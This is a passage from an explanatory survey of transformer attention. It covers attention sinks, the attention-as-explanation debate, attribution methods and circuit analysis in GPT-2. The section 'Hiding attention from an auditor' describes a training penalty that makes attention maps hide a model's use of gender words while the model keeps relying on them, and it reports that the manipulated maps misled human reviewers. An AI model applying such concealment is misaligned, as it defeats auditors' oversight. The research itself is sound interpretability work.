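Barbero and colleagues suggest that attending to the first token limits how much the whole network mixes information between positions. Every attention layer averages vectors from different positions, and after enough layers the vectors may become too similar to tell apart. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring dollops of paint until only one color is left. A head that attends to a sink contributes little to this averaging.

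Barbero and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much a small change at one token can affect another token's vector in the last layer. The limit adds up the contributions of all routes between the two tokens through the layers, each in proportion to the product of the attention weights along it. If sinks reduce the weight at each of three steps on a route from 0.5 to 0.05, that route contributes a thousandth as much. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model the change would also affect them.

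Longer texts and deeper models have more routes, so under this account, both should have more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters, each on 5 billion tokens, using a different sequence length for each model. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, although the models reached similar losses. The Llama figures also fit the prediction, but those models differ in width and training as well as depth.

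In another test, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they had removed the start token. However, removing the start token can also damage a model's performance. In a small model always trained with a start token, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may therefore come from this kind of damage.

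Over-mixing also cannot be the only cause, because Ran-Milo's one-layer models form sinks without repeated mixing. It is still compatible with the idle-head explanation, since an idle head limits mixing.

The sink depends on the first token's position rather than its meaning. When Barbero and colleagues trained a model without a fixed start token, 65% of its heads still formed sinks at the first token, whatever it was. With a causal mask, the first position is the only one that every token can attend to.

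### How GPT-2 builds its sink

These explanations leave open how so many different queries can all match one key. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the answer in the smallest GPT-2 model. Its heads add a fixed vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. Each dot product then includes the term

$$b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$$

which depends only on the position that the head attends to. Every query gets the same amount of it.

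GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. The first layer's MLP turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with three extremely large entries. In later layers, $W_K$ converts this signal into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias, so the first position gets a high attention score from every position.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step by changing the model and measuring the average attention to the first position in texts of 40 tokens:

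| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP's signals for positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Set the three columns of $W_K$ for the large entries to zero | 0.367 |
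| Set three random columns to zero | 0.563 |

The processed position signal accounted for nearly all of the sink, and the token's identity made no difference. The other parts explain only some of it, so GPT-2 must have more ways to produce a high score.

Attention sinks also form in other models that lack one or another of query biases, MLPs and position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training builds sinks from whatever parts are available. They explain how GPT-2 forms its sink but leave open what the sink is for.

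In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) studied newer models by comparing different prompts at the same layer of the same model. They found that the pattern of variation among the tokens' vectors changed about two to three layers before a sink appeared. Editing this pattern changed later attention, which is evidence that it plays a causal role. But the same kind of edit weakened sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

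### Can the first token carry information?

Some researchers think sinks store information for later use. A start token can store very little, because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. Its vector is therefore almost the same for every prompt, though it can still supply a useful constant. If the first token is an ordinary word, it can also pass on its own meaning, and a sink later in the text can collect information from the tokens before it.

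In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the start token can carry information about the prompt. In one layer, they removed the causal mask for that token only, so it could attend to the whole prompt. Its vector could then be used to identify the right prompt out of 500 in up to 68% of cases for one model and 97% for another.

The change also weakened the sink, by 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL. Llama's average score on four text tasks rose from 56.2 to 60.9 with the same step-by-step prompting. Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and task, using a tenth of the data, which they excluded from the final test. The result shows that models can use information placed at this position, but not that ordinary start tokens carry any.

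### What happens when a head can switch itself off

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to do nothing, giving them another way should make the sinks disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), using a model with 15 billion parameters. They multiplied each head's weighted average by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the attending position. When those numbers are near zero, the head outputs almost nothing, no matter where it attends.

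Average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Weaker versions of the gate had much less effect:

| Gate | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head, one number per entry | 4.8% |
| Separate for each head, one number in total | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Applied to the values before averaging | 29.7% |
| The same for every input | 36.4% |
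| Separate for each head, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The last row is the most informative. Like the best gate, this one depends on the input, but it cannot close, and the sink stays almost as strong. This is good evidence for the idle-head explanation, but it does not rule out over-mixing, because a closed gate also stops a head from mixing tokens.

The gate on the values also reduced the largest activations from about 1,053 to 125 but left a sizeable sink. Some models can therefore have a sink without extreme activations like those in GPT-2. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists circuits built on such outliers as one kind of explanation for sinks, alongside the limits of softmax and implicit attention biases.

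The best gate improved predictions slightly. On a test of long-context abilities, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated model 79.5 at 32,000 tokens. After Qiu and colleagues extended both models' context windows to 128,000 tokens, the scores were 58.8 and 31.7. Sinks therefore seem to do little harm at the lengths a model trained on, but may make the model harder to extend to longer contexts.

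Other remedies have worked less well. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned parameter that could absorb attention in place of a real token. Some heads used it, but others kept attending to the first token, and the final model does not include it. Rizwan and colleagues found no benefit from gating in models with about a million parameters, but these are probably too small to tell us much about large models. They note that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gates in its 24 softmax layers, and that nobody has published measurements of its attention to the first token.

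One result suggests that softmax may not be the whole explanation. Mamba models carry a running state forward and have no softmax attention, but their calculations can be rewritten as attention-like weights. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink in these weights that grows stronger in deeper layers. But Ran-Milo cites earlier work as showing that Mamba-based models have no sinks, so whether they do may depend on how one defines attention in a model without attention heads.

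### When sinks form during training

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed sinks and induction heads through the training of three models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters. OLMoE has 7 billion but uses only about 1 billion for each token. Xu planned ten checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) for each model, but examined only eight for OLMoE.

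Xu counted a head as a sink if its attention to the first token was at least 30 times a uniform baseline. In sequences of 256 tokens, an attention weight of about 0.11 can meet this threshold, so these percentages are not comparable with those for Llama.

| Model | Share of heads that were sinks, by training tokens |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 11% at 6 billion, 46% at 80 billion, 58% at 300 billion |
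| OLMo 1B | 7% at 117 billion, 70% at 264 billion, 81% at 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE | 42% at 104 billion, 51% at 419 billion, 76% at 5,117 billion |

In OLMo, the number of sink heads jumped from 19 to 180 out of 256 between two neighboring checkpoints. The first 19 were all in the fourth, fifth and sixth layers. OLMoE was trained on the same text, but its number of sink heads changed gradually, so the text alone does not determine how suddenly sinks appear.

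No model had a sink in its first two layers at any checkpoint. Xu calls this an architectural property, but Gemma's apostrophe head is in the first layer, so the pattern cannot hold for all transformers. The GPT-2 circuit may partly explain the pattern, because the signal that attracts attention there comes from the first layer's MLP, which runs after that layer's attention heads.

Induction heads appeared before sink heads in the two OLMo models. OLMo had three induction heads by 23 billion training tokens, but it took until 264 billion for half of its heads to become sinks. OLMoE reached the same milestones at 20 billion and 419 billion tokens. The size of the gap depends on the chosen milestones, since a tenth of OLMoE's heads were already sinks by 41 billion tokens. In Pythia, both kinds of head appeared by the same checkpoint, at about 6 billion tokens, so Xu could not tell which came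 first.

The set of induction heads also changed after it formed. Xu found that, in each model, about a third of the heads in either the earliest or the final set were in both (0.33, 0.33 and 0.29). OLMo kept all its early heads, and its overlap is low because others joined later. But in OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1.

Whether an early induction head still mattered at the end of training depended on what it later became. Three of these heads in Pythia became sinks. Ablating them when they formed lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens by 10.2 percentage points, but ablating them at the end of training did not lower accuracy. One of OLMoE's early heads instead came to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token, and ablating it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large share of the final accuracy of only about 4%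 to 5%.

Sinks, by contrast, never became anything else in these runs. This may be partly because training only slowly restores a head's attention to positions that now receive almost none. Xu had only one training run per model, so which heads changed, and when, could differ in another run.

### Reading an attention map with a sink in it

On an attention map, a sink looks like the strongest selection the head makes. In the example above, a weight of 0.99 on the start token means that the head found no match, while the same weight on "Aunt" would mean that it found one. Only the value vectors distinguish the two cases.

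Sinks can also occur at tokens other than the first. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in the translation model NLLB-200, language tags and punctuation receive high attention wherever they occur. The paper recommends filtering out such tokens before using attention weights to match words between languages or compare texts.

Filtering can create a different error. If we remove the start token from our example and rescale the other weights to add up to one, the weight on "Aunt" goes from 0.007 back to 0.67. The map now looks identical to the original head's, even though the original head moved a lot of information from "Aunt" and this one moved almost none.

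A head that acts as a sink on one kind of text isn't necessarily useless. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2 7B, found by Guo and colleagues in 2024, that attends almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia articles but shows varied patterns in program code. Its attention maps for Wikipedia alone would wrongly suggest that it does nothing.

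## Does an attention map explain the model's output?

In the late 2010s, researchers often explained a model's output by highlighting the words with the highest attention weights. For example, if a model classified a film review as negative and attended most to "waste", they would highlight "waste" as the reason for the answer. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a reader and faithful if it identifies what caused the output, and an attention map can be plausible without being faithful. In 2019, several groups tested whether attention maps were faithful.

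Their experiments are now mostly of historical interest because they used small classifiers, not transformers that generate text. A typical model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and computes a vector for each word. A single attention layer averaged these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a label. This should have been an easy case, since the model had only one attention pattern, which fed almost directly into the label.

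### Changing the weights but not the answer

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and with the effect of leaving the word out. On a scale where 1 means two measures rank the words identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated, attention and gradients scored about 0.35 for sentences from film reviews and 0.44 for whole reviews. For posts about hockey and baseball, the scores were 0.07 and 0.21 for the two classes.

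Jain and Wallace also expected that different attention would produce a different output. To test this, they kept the rest of the trained model fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights favored "waste", while the alternative weights favored words such as "was". With both sets of weights, the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. For many texts, they found very different weights that produced nearly the same output. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where changing the attention did change the output, perhaps because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis.

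Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of rearranging them. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the model's label changed. Some of their models attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. For 84% to 90% of texts, neither removing the highest weight nor removing a random one changed these models' labels.

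Serrano and Smith then removed words or sentences one after another until the label changed. If attention ranks them by importance, removing the most attended ones first should change the label quickly. Removing them in order of gradient was often faster. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order. A weakness of this test is that if a text contains the same evidence several times, the label can survive the removal of a word that contributed to it.

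Both studies suggest that the problem arises when a model mixes information between words before applying attention. When Jain and Wallace used a model that processed each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. In Serrano and Smith's models without mixing, attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. In a BiLSTM, the vector at "time" in "what a waste of time" can contain information about "waste", so moving attention between the two words may change the output very little. The weights accurately describe how the layer averages its vectors, but each vector also contains information about other words.

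### Must an explanation be the only one?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as independent of the model that computes them. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce the alternative weights. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the classifier reduces them to one number, so many different weightings can give the same result.

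Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four stricter tests. The first replaced the learned weights with equal ones, to check whether a task needed attention at all. On two sets of news texts, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy in which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They concluded that these datasets cannot settle the dispute. The second test trained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention normally varies. It varied a great deal for hospital records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for those records less surprising.

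In the third test, they trained a simple model that looks at each word separately, and they supplied the attention weights from outside. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. The fourth test trained a complete adversarial model to copy the original's predictions while attending differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter then passed its weights to the simple model as well:

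| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Whole reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were better guides than equal weights on all four tasks, and far better than the adversarial weights on three, so they are not arbitrary. But a word can be useful for a task even if a given model didn't rely on it. The test is therefore better evidence of which words are useful than of what caused the BiLSTM's answers.

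Wiegreffe and Pinter also conceded part of the original claim. Their adversarial models matched the original model's accuracy with quite different attention, although the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace found by searching separately for each text. They concluded that attention may still serve as a plausible explanation, but anyone who wants a single faithful one should be cautious. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and that other researchers have argued that the answer depends heavily on the task.

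### Hiding attention from an auditor

An auditor might use attention to check whether a hiring model relies on gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how a developer could defeat such a check. They chose a set of forbidden words, such as "she" and "Mr", and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - a)$$

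Here $a$ is the share of attention on the forbidden words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 4.6 when the share is 0.99 and almost zero when the share is 0.001.

One task was to identify the gender of people in biographies. The researchers had labeled each biography using only its pronouns. BERT reached 72.8% accuracy without the pronouns and 100% with them. In the second case, the head that attended to the pronouns most gave them 99.7% of its attention at the position used for the answer. After training with the penalty, this share was below 0.001%, but accuracy was still 99.9%, which the model could not have reached without using the pronouns.

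The maps also misled people. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students attention maps from BiLSTMs that used gender to help distinguish surgeons from other physicians. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, but none when they saw manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). Three people are too few to reliably estimate how often such manipulation would mislead people.

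The models kept using the hidden words in at least two ways. The BiLSTM moved information about pronouns to neighboring words before the attention layer, so it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly when all attention to pronouns was set to zero after training. A model that could not move information this way made the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that a tiny attention weight was enough to pass them on. Its accuracy dropped to about 50% when those weights were set to zero.

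### Why maps are harder to interpret in a transformer

Ordinary transformers have the same two properties, even when no one is trying to hide anything. Attention sinks show that the length of the value vector matters as much as the attention weight. Information also mixes between positions in every layer, so a map can highlight a word that seems irrelevant, such as the "a" in the earlier example about Zambia.

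In transformers, the contributions of different heads can also cancel, as when some GPT-2 heads promote a name that others suppress. Some of what determines the output bypasses attention through the residual stream and the MLP layers. Equally accurate models can also learn different attention patterns, so a map may partly reflect training details such as the learning rate.

Researchers have developed several corrections, each of which addresses some of these problems.

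### Weighting attention by what it moves

The simplest correction is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head would add for that position. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed this measure:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

We can apply it to the version of "Aunt Sally smiled" with a start token. In that example, $W_O$ only places the value vector's two numbers in two slots, so it doesn't change the vector's length.

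| Position | Attention weight | Length of transformed value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.990 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Aunt | 0.007 | 10 | 0.07 |
| Sally | 0.002 | 10 | 0.02 |
| smiled | 0.001 | 14.1 | 0.01 |

The start token dominates less, and all the contributions are small. In the head without a start token, "Aunt" contributed 6.7, about a hundred times more. This distinguishes the two heads, which looked identical when we removed the sink and rescaled the other weights.

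In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that separator tokens and punctuation receive large attention weights but contribute little. The more attention a head gave the separator, the shorter the separator's vector tended to be (correlation −0.69). This supports the idea that heads use such tokens to do nothing. BERT also reduces the influence of common words through shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. In a German-English translation model, combining attention weight with vector length also matched words between the two languages more accurately than attention weights alone.

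However, the measure ignores direction. In the earlier example with "keys" and "cabinet", the two value vectors were (0.6, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6). With equal weights of 1/3, each contributes 0.28 by this measure, but the vectors sum to zero. The measure also covers only what moves between positions in one layer and doesn't trace where that information came from.

### Following attention through the layers

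Attention rollout traces information back to the input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, the method represents the residual stream by assuming that half of each position's new vector comes from attention and half from its old vector:

$$\hat{A} = 0.5A + 0.5I$$

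$A$ is the table of attention weights in a layer, usually averaged over its heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which maps each position only to itself. Multiplying the tables of successive layers adds up every route from an input token to a later position.

Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, "Sally" gives "Aunt" a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, while "smiled" gives "Aunt" and "Sally" 0.2 each and itself 0.6. In the second, "Sally" divides its attention equally between "Aunt" and itself, while "smiled" gives "Sally" 0.8, itself 0.2 and "Aunt" nothing. After we mix in the residual stream, the product is

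$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.25&0.75&0\\0&0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.4&0.6&0\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.55&0.45&0\\0.22&0.30&0.48\end{pmatrix}$$

The second layer's matrix comes first, and the rows and columns are in the order "Aunt", "Sally", "smiled". The bottom row shows that "smiled" gets 0.22 of its information from "Aunt", even though it doesn't attend to "Aunt" in the second layer. Of this, 0.16 comes through "Sally" and 0.06 from "smiled" attending directly to "Aunt" in the first layer.

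Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each input token. Both methods matched gradients and the effect of blanking out words more closely than raw attention did. But *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that Abnar and Zuidema compared them only with raw attention and did not use benchmarks whose importance scores were independent of the model.

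Rollout also has some of the same problems as raw attention. It ignores the values, so it still counts a sink with a near-zero value as a major source of information. It also ignores the MLP layers and assumes an equal split between attention and the residual stream, which may not hold in a real model.

### Relevance for a particular output

Raw attention and rollout give the same map whichever output we want to explain, so they can't separate why a model favored "are" from why it did not favor "is". Gradients can separate the two questions. In the example with "keys" and "cabinet", one training step brought the weights to 0.40 and 0.27. If we leave the values unchanged, the score of "are" rises by 0.6 for each unit of attention to "keys" and falls by 0.6 for each unit to "cabinet". Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives "keys" a relevance of 0.24 for "are" and "cabinet" a relevance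 of −0.16, and the signs are reversed for "is".

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combines gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the chosen output's score and works backward, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it. The paper's method computes a relevance for each head's attention, uses gradients to make it specific to the chosen output, removes negative contributions and combines the results across layers.

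Removing negative contributions makes the map easier to read but hides evidence against an output, such as the effect of "cabinet" on "are". A gradient also describes only small changes around the current input. Jain and Wallace used gradients to test attention, but warned against treating gradients as the truth about what matters to a model. If two methods disagree, at least one is incomplete, and we have to change something in the model and measure the result to find out which.

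### Moving attention in models that generate text

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, extended the dispute to models that generate text. They tested the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation act as relays that help a model retain earlier text. They added a fixed amount, up to 2, to the attention scores of all such tokens in every head and layer before the softmax. If attention to these tokens helps the model retain earlier text, increasing it should improve the model's use of context.

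They first confirmed that attention had moved. With the largest increase, these tokens received 16% to 24% more attention than before. This is a relative change, for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 3.2 1B, so it does not mean that a fifth of all attention moved. Performance did not follow:

| Model | Effect on the use of context |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No significant improvement |
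| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at long ones |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Up to 5 points worse, in only two runs |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing rather than drives it, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions back, so attention at longer distances may have changed less. They also pushed every head in the same direction, which could disrupt some heads while helping others. Even if raising attention across all heads does little, where particular heads attend can still decide an answer, as Sen Sharma and colleagues showed in their experiments with filter heads.

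In a second test, the models read four facts about people with invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three. Llama 3.2 1B succeeded in 35.5% of trials when the fact was 10 tokens away and 58.5% when it was 80 tokens away. OPT's success rate rose from 36.0% to 84.0%. Average attention fell more steeply with distance in Llama, and Dangal and Shakya argue that the results therefore contradict what we would expect from attention. But Llama also did worse, which is what we would expect if attention mattered. The better evidence for their view is that both models improved with distance while average attention fell. This evidence is also uncertain, because increasing the distance changed the spacing between the facts.

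Dangal and Shakya also inserted new commas, mostly between content words. At 80 tokens, this lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007, whereas inserting random words lowered it by 0.029. They suggest that a comma helps because of the information the model computes at its position, rather than the amount of attention it receives. However, they inserted the random words at random places, so position may explain part of the difference.

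### What attention maps are good for

Attention maps are an easy way to form hypotheses about what a head does. For example, on a text that repeats itself, an induction head shows up as a diagonal line, because each token attends to a position the same distance back. A researcher who sees this line can guess what the head does and then test the guess on random tokens.

Attention maps can also be useful in large numbers. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated attention patterns as images. They collected 72 million of them from three StarCoder2 models (3 to 15 billion parameters) as the models completed Java code, and trained a vision model, AP-MAE, to fill in hidden parts of each pattern. Because a few tokens receive most of the attention, they had to put the weights on a logarithmic scale before AP-MAE could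 learn the fainter structure.

The researchers then used AP-MAE to group similar patterns for each head. Some groups resembled known types such as induction heads, and others contained square shapes they had not seen described before. The squares did not appear when the input was random tokens, which suggests they reflect something in the code.

Katzy and colleagues then tested whether the patterns could reveal errors. A classifier received only the group that each head's pattern belonged to and predicted whether the model's completion was correct. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right about 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, and was most accurate when the task was predicting line endings. So attention patterns contain some information about whether an answer is right, but too little to rely on alone.

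The classifier also showed which heads were most informative. For line endings in the largest model, half of 2,000 completions were originally correct, and switching off a few of these heads produced a net gain of 271 correct answers. Switching off too many of them made every originally correct answer wrong, while removing random heads caused a more gradual decline. The patterns therefore identified heads that affect the output but did not show what those heads do. Katzy and colleagues recommend the method for choosing which heads to study in more detail.

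## How can one test what a head does?

An attention map can suggest what a head does. To test this, researchers calculate the head's contribution to the output, or change something inside the model and measure the effect. They developed many of these methods on one small task, called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once and the indirect object of "gave".

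Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's final score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the average was 3.56, so the right name typically got about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. For comparison, they used sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". These have no single right answer because no name repeats.

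GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers number both from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

### Direct contribution

Because the residual stream is a sum, we can calculate how much a head's own output at the final "to" favors "Mary" over "John":

$$\text{direct contribution} = \frac{(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot o_h}{S}$$

Here $o_h$ is the vector that the head adds at "to", and the two $u$ vectors represent the names in the model's final matrix. LayerNorm, a normalisation step, divides the residual stream by $S$ before that matrix is applied. A contribution of 1 multiplies the ratio of the probability of "Mary" to that of "John" by about 2.7.

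The calculation shows which heads directly push the model toward the answer. It does not prove that the model depends on them, since another component might supply the same push if they were removed. It also misses heads that affect the answer only by influencing other heads.

Wang and colleagues measured a slightly broader quantity that includes effects passing through MLP layers. Only a few late heads had a large effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 pushed the output toward "Mary", and on average 0.59 of their attention went to that name. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed many names through each head's OV circuit. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attended to "Mary" but lowered its score,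 so the researchers called them negative name movers. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues later analysed.

### Ablation

Ablation tests whether the model does worse without a head. The result depends on what replaces the head's output:

| Type | Replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Later layers may rely on the head's usual output |
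| Mean | The head's average output over a set of texts | Keeps whatever those texts have in common |
| Resample | The head's output on another text | Depends on which text supplies it |

Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead. Every sentence in their task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, which removes that information but keeps the grammar.

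If disabling a head lowers performance, the model was using something in the head's output, though not necessarily the information the researcher had in mind. If performance doesn't drop, the head may still matter. In one experiment, removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task.

### Activation patching

With activation patching, researchers can ask what information a head's output carries. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copy an internal value from one run into the other. For example, we could change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, and then insert a head's output from the original run. The usual measure is how much of the original logit difference comes back:

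$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{changed}}{\text{original} - \text{changed}}$$

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a recovery of 1.02 for head 9.9 on this task, 0.32 for 9.6, 0.11 for 10.0 and −0.54 for 10.7. The first three add up to 1.45, so these numbers are not shares of a whole. They also don't identify a head's role. The paper interprets 10.7's negative value as a sign that it is a backup head, which takes over for other heads, whereas Wang and colleagues had classified it as a negative name mover.

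A high recovery doesn't prove that the head computed the information, because it may only have passed on an earlier head's output. Patching also cannot detect anything that the two prompts share. Both versions of our sentence repeat a name, so a head that signals only that some name is repeated would show no effect, though the three-name sentences would reveal it.

### Path patching

Patching a head's output normally affects everything that comes later. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one route at a time, for example from an early head to the queries of the name movers:

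1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a three-name sentence, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original again with the early head's output from the three-name sentence, but hold all other heads at their original outputs. Save the queries that the name movers would now compute.
3. Run the original once more with only those queries replaced, and measure the logit difference.

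They started at the output and worked backward. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 strongly affected the name movers' queries. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". The S-inhibition heads attend from "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. The information they read there comes from heads that detect the repetition.

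The finished circuit has 26 heads of seven types. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists most of them by number:

| Type | Heads | Attention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to first "John" | Marks "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" to first "John" | Signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | Four heads | second "John" to "went" | Signals the repetition and its position |
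| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" to second "John" | Steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" to "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" to "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads | Varies | Mostly matters when name movers are missing |

The induction heads have an unusual job here. Copying "went" would not help, but their output tells later heads where the first "John" was.

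Path patching shows that a path matters, but not what information it carries. To identify that information, Wang and colleagues varied the names and their positions separately. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. This did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much. The S-inhibition heads therefore mainly receive information about the repeated name's position.

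### Blocking attention between two positions

Attention blocking tests whether information has to pass directly from one position to another. In one or more heads, the researcher sets the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later tokens.

Blocking attention to one word raises the weights on the others, because the softmax makes the weights add up to one. Suppose a name mover gives "Mary" a weight of 0.59 and the first "John" 0.10. If we block "Mary", the weight on "John" rises to 0.24. The model may then answer "John" partly because it gained information about "John" as well as losing "Mary". A drop in performance also doesn't prove that the blocked word itself mattered, since its position may hold information from elsewhere. In this circuit, "went" matters because an earlier head has marked it as following "John".

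If blocking attention between two tokens changes nothing, the model may be getting the same information another way. For example, blocking attention from the second "John" to the first would stop the duplicate-token heads, but the induction heads could still detect the repetition through "went".

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a blunter variant that makes the attention weights within each chosen head equal, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with whole classifiers. These heads still move information but no longer select which information to move.

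### How well the circuit held up

The model kept 87% of its logit difference when every head outside the circuit was ablated. But this test can't show that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's logit difference, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46.

Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contained everything relevant, performance should drop equally in both. It did for random sets of heads and for whole types of heads. However, a search for the worst cases found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model evidently has ways to do the task that the circuit leaves out.

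The researchers used the circuit to predict how to make the model fail. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. After they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%.

### What sparse autoencoders changed

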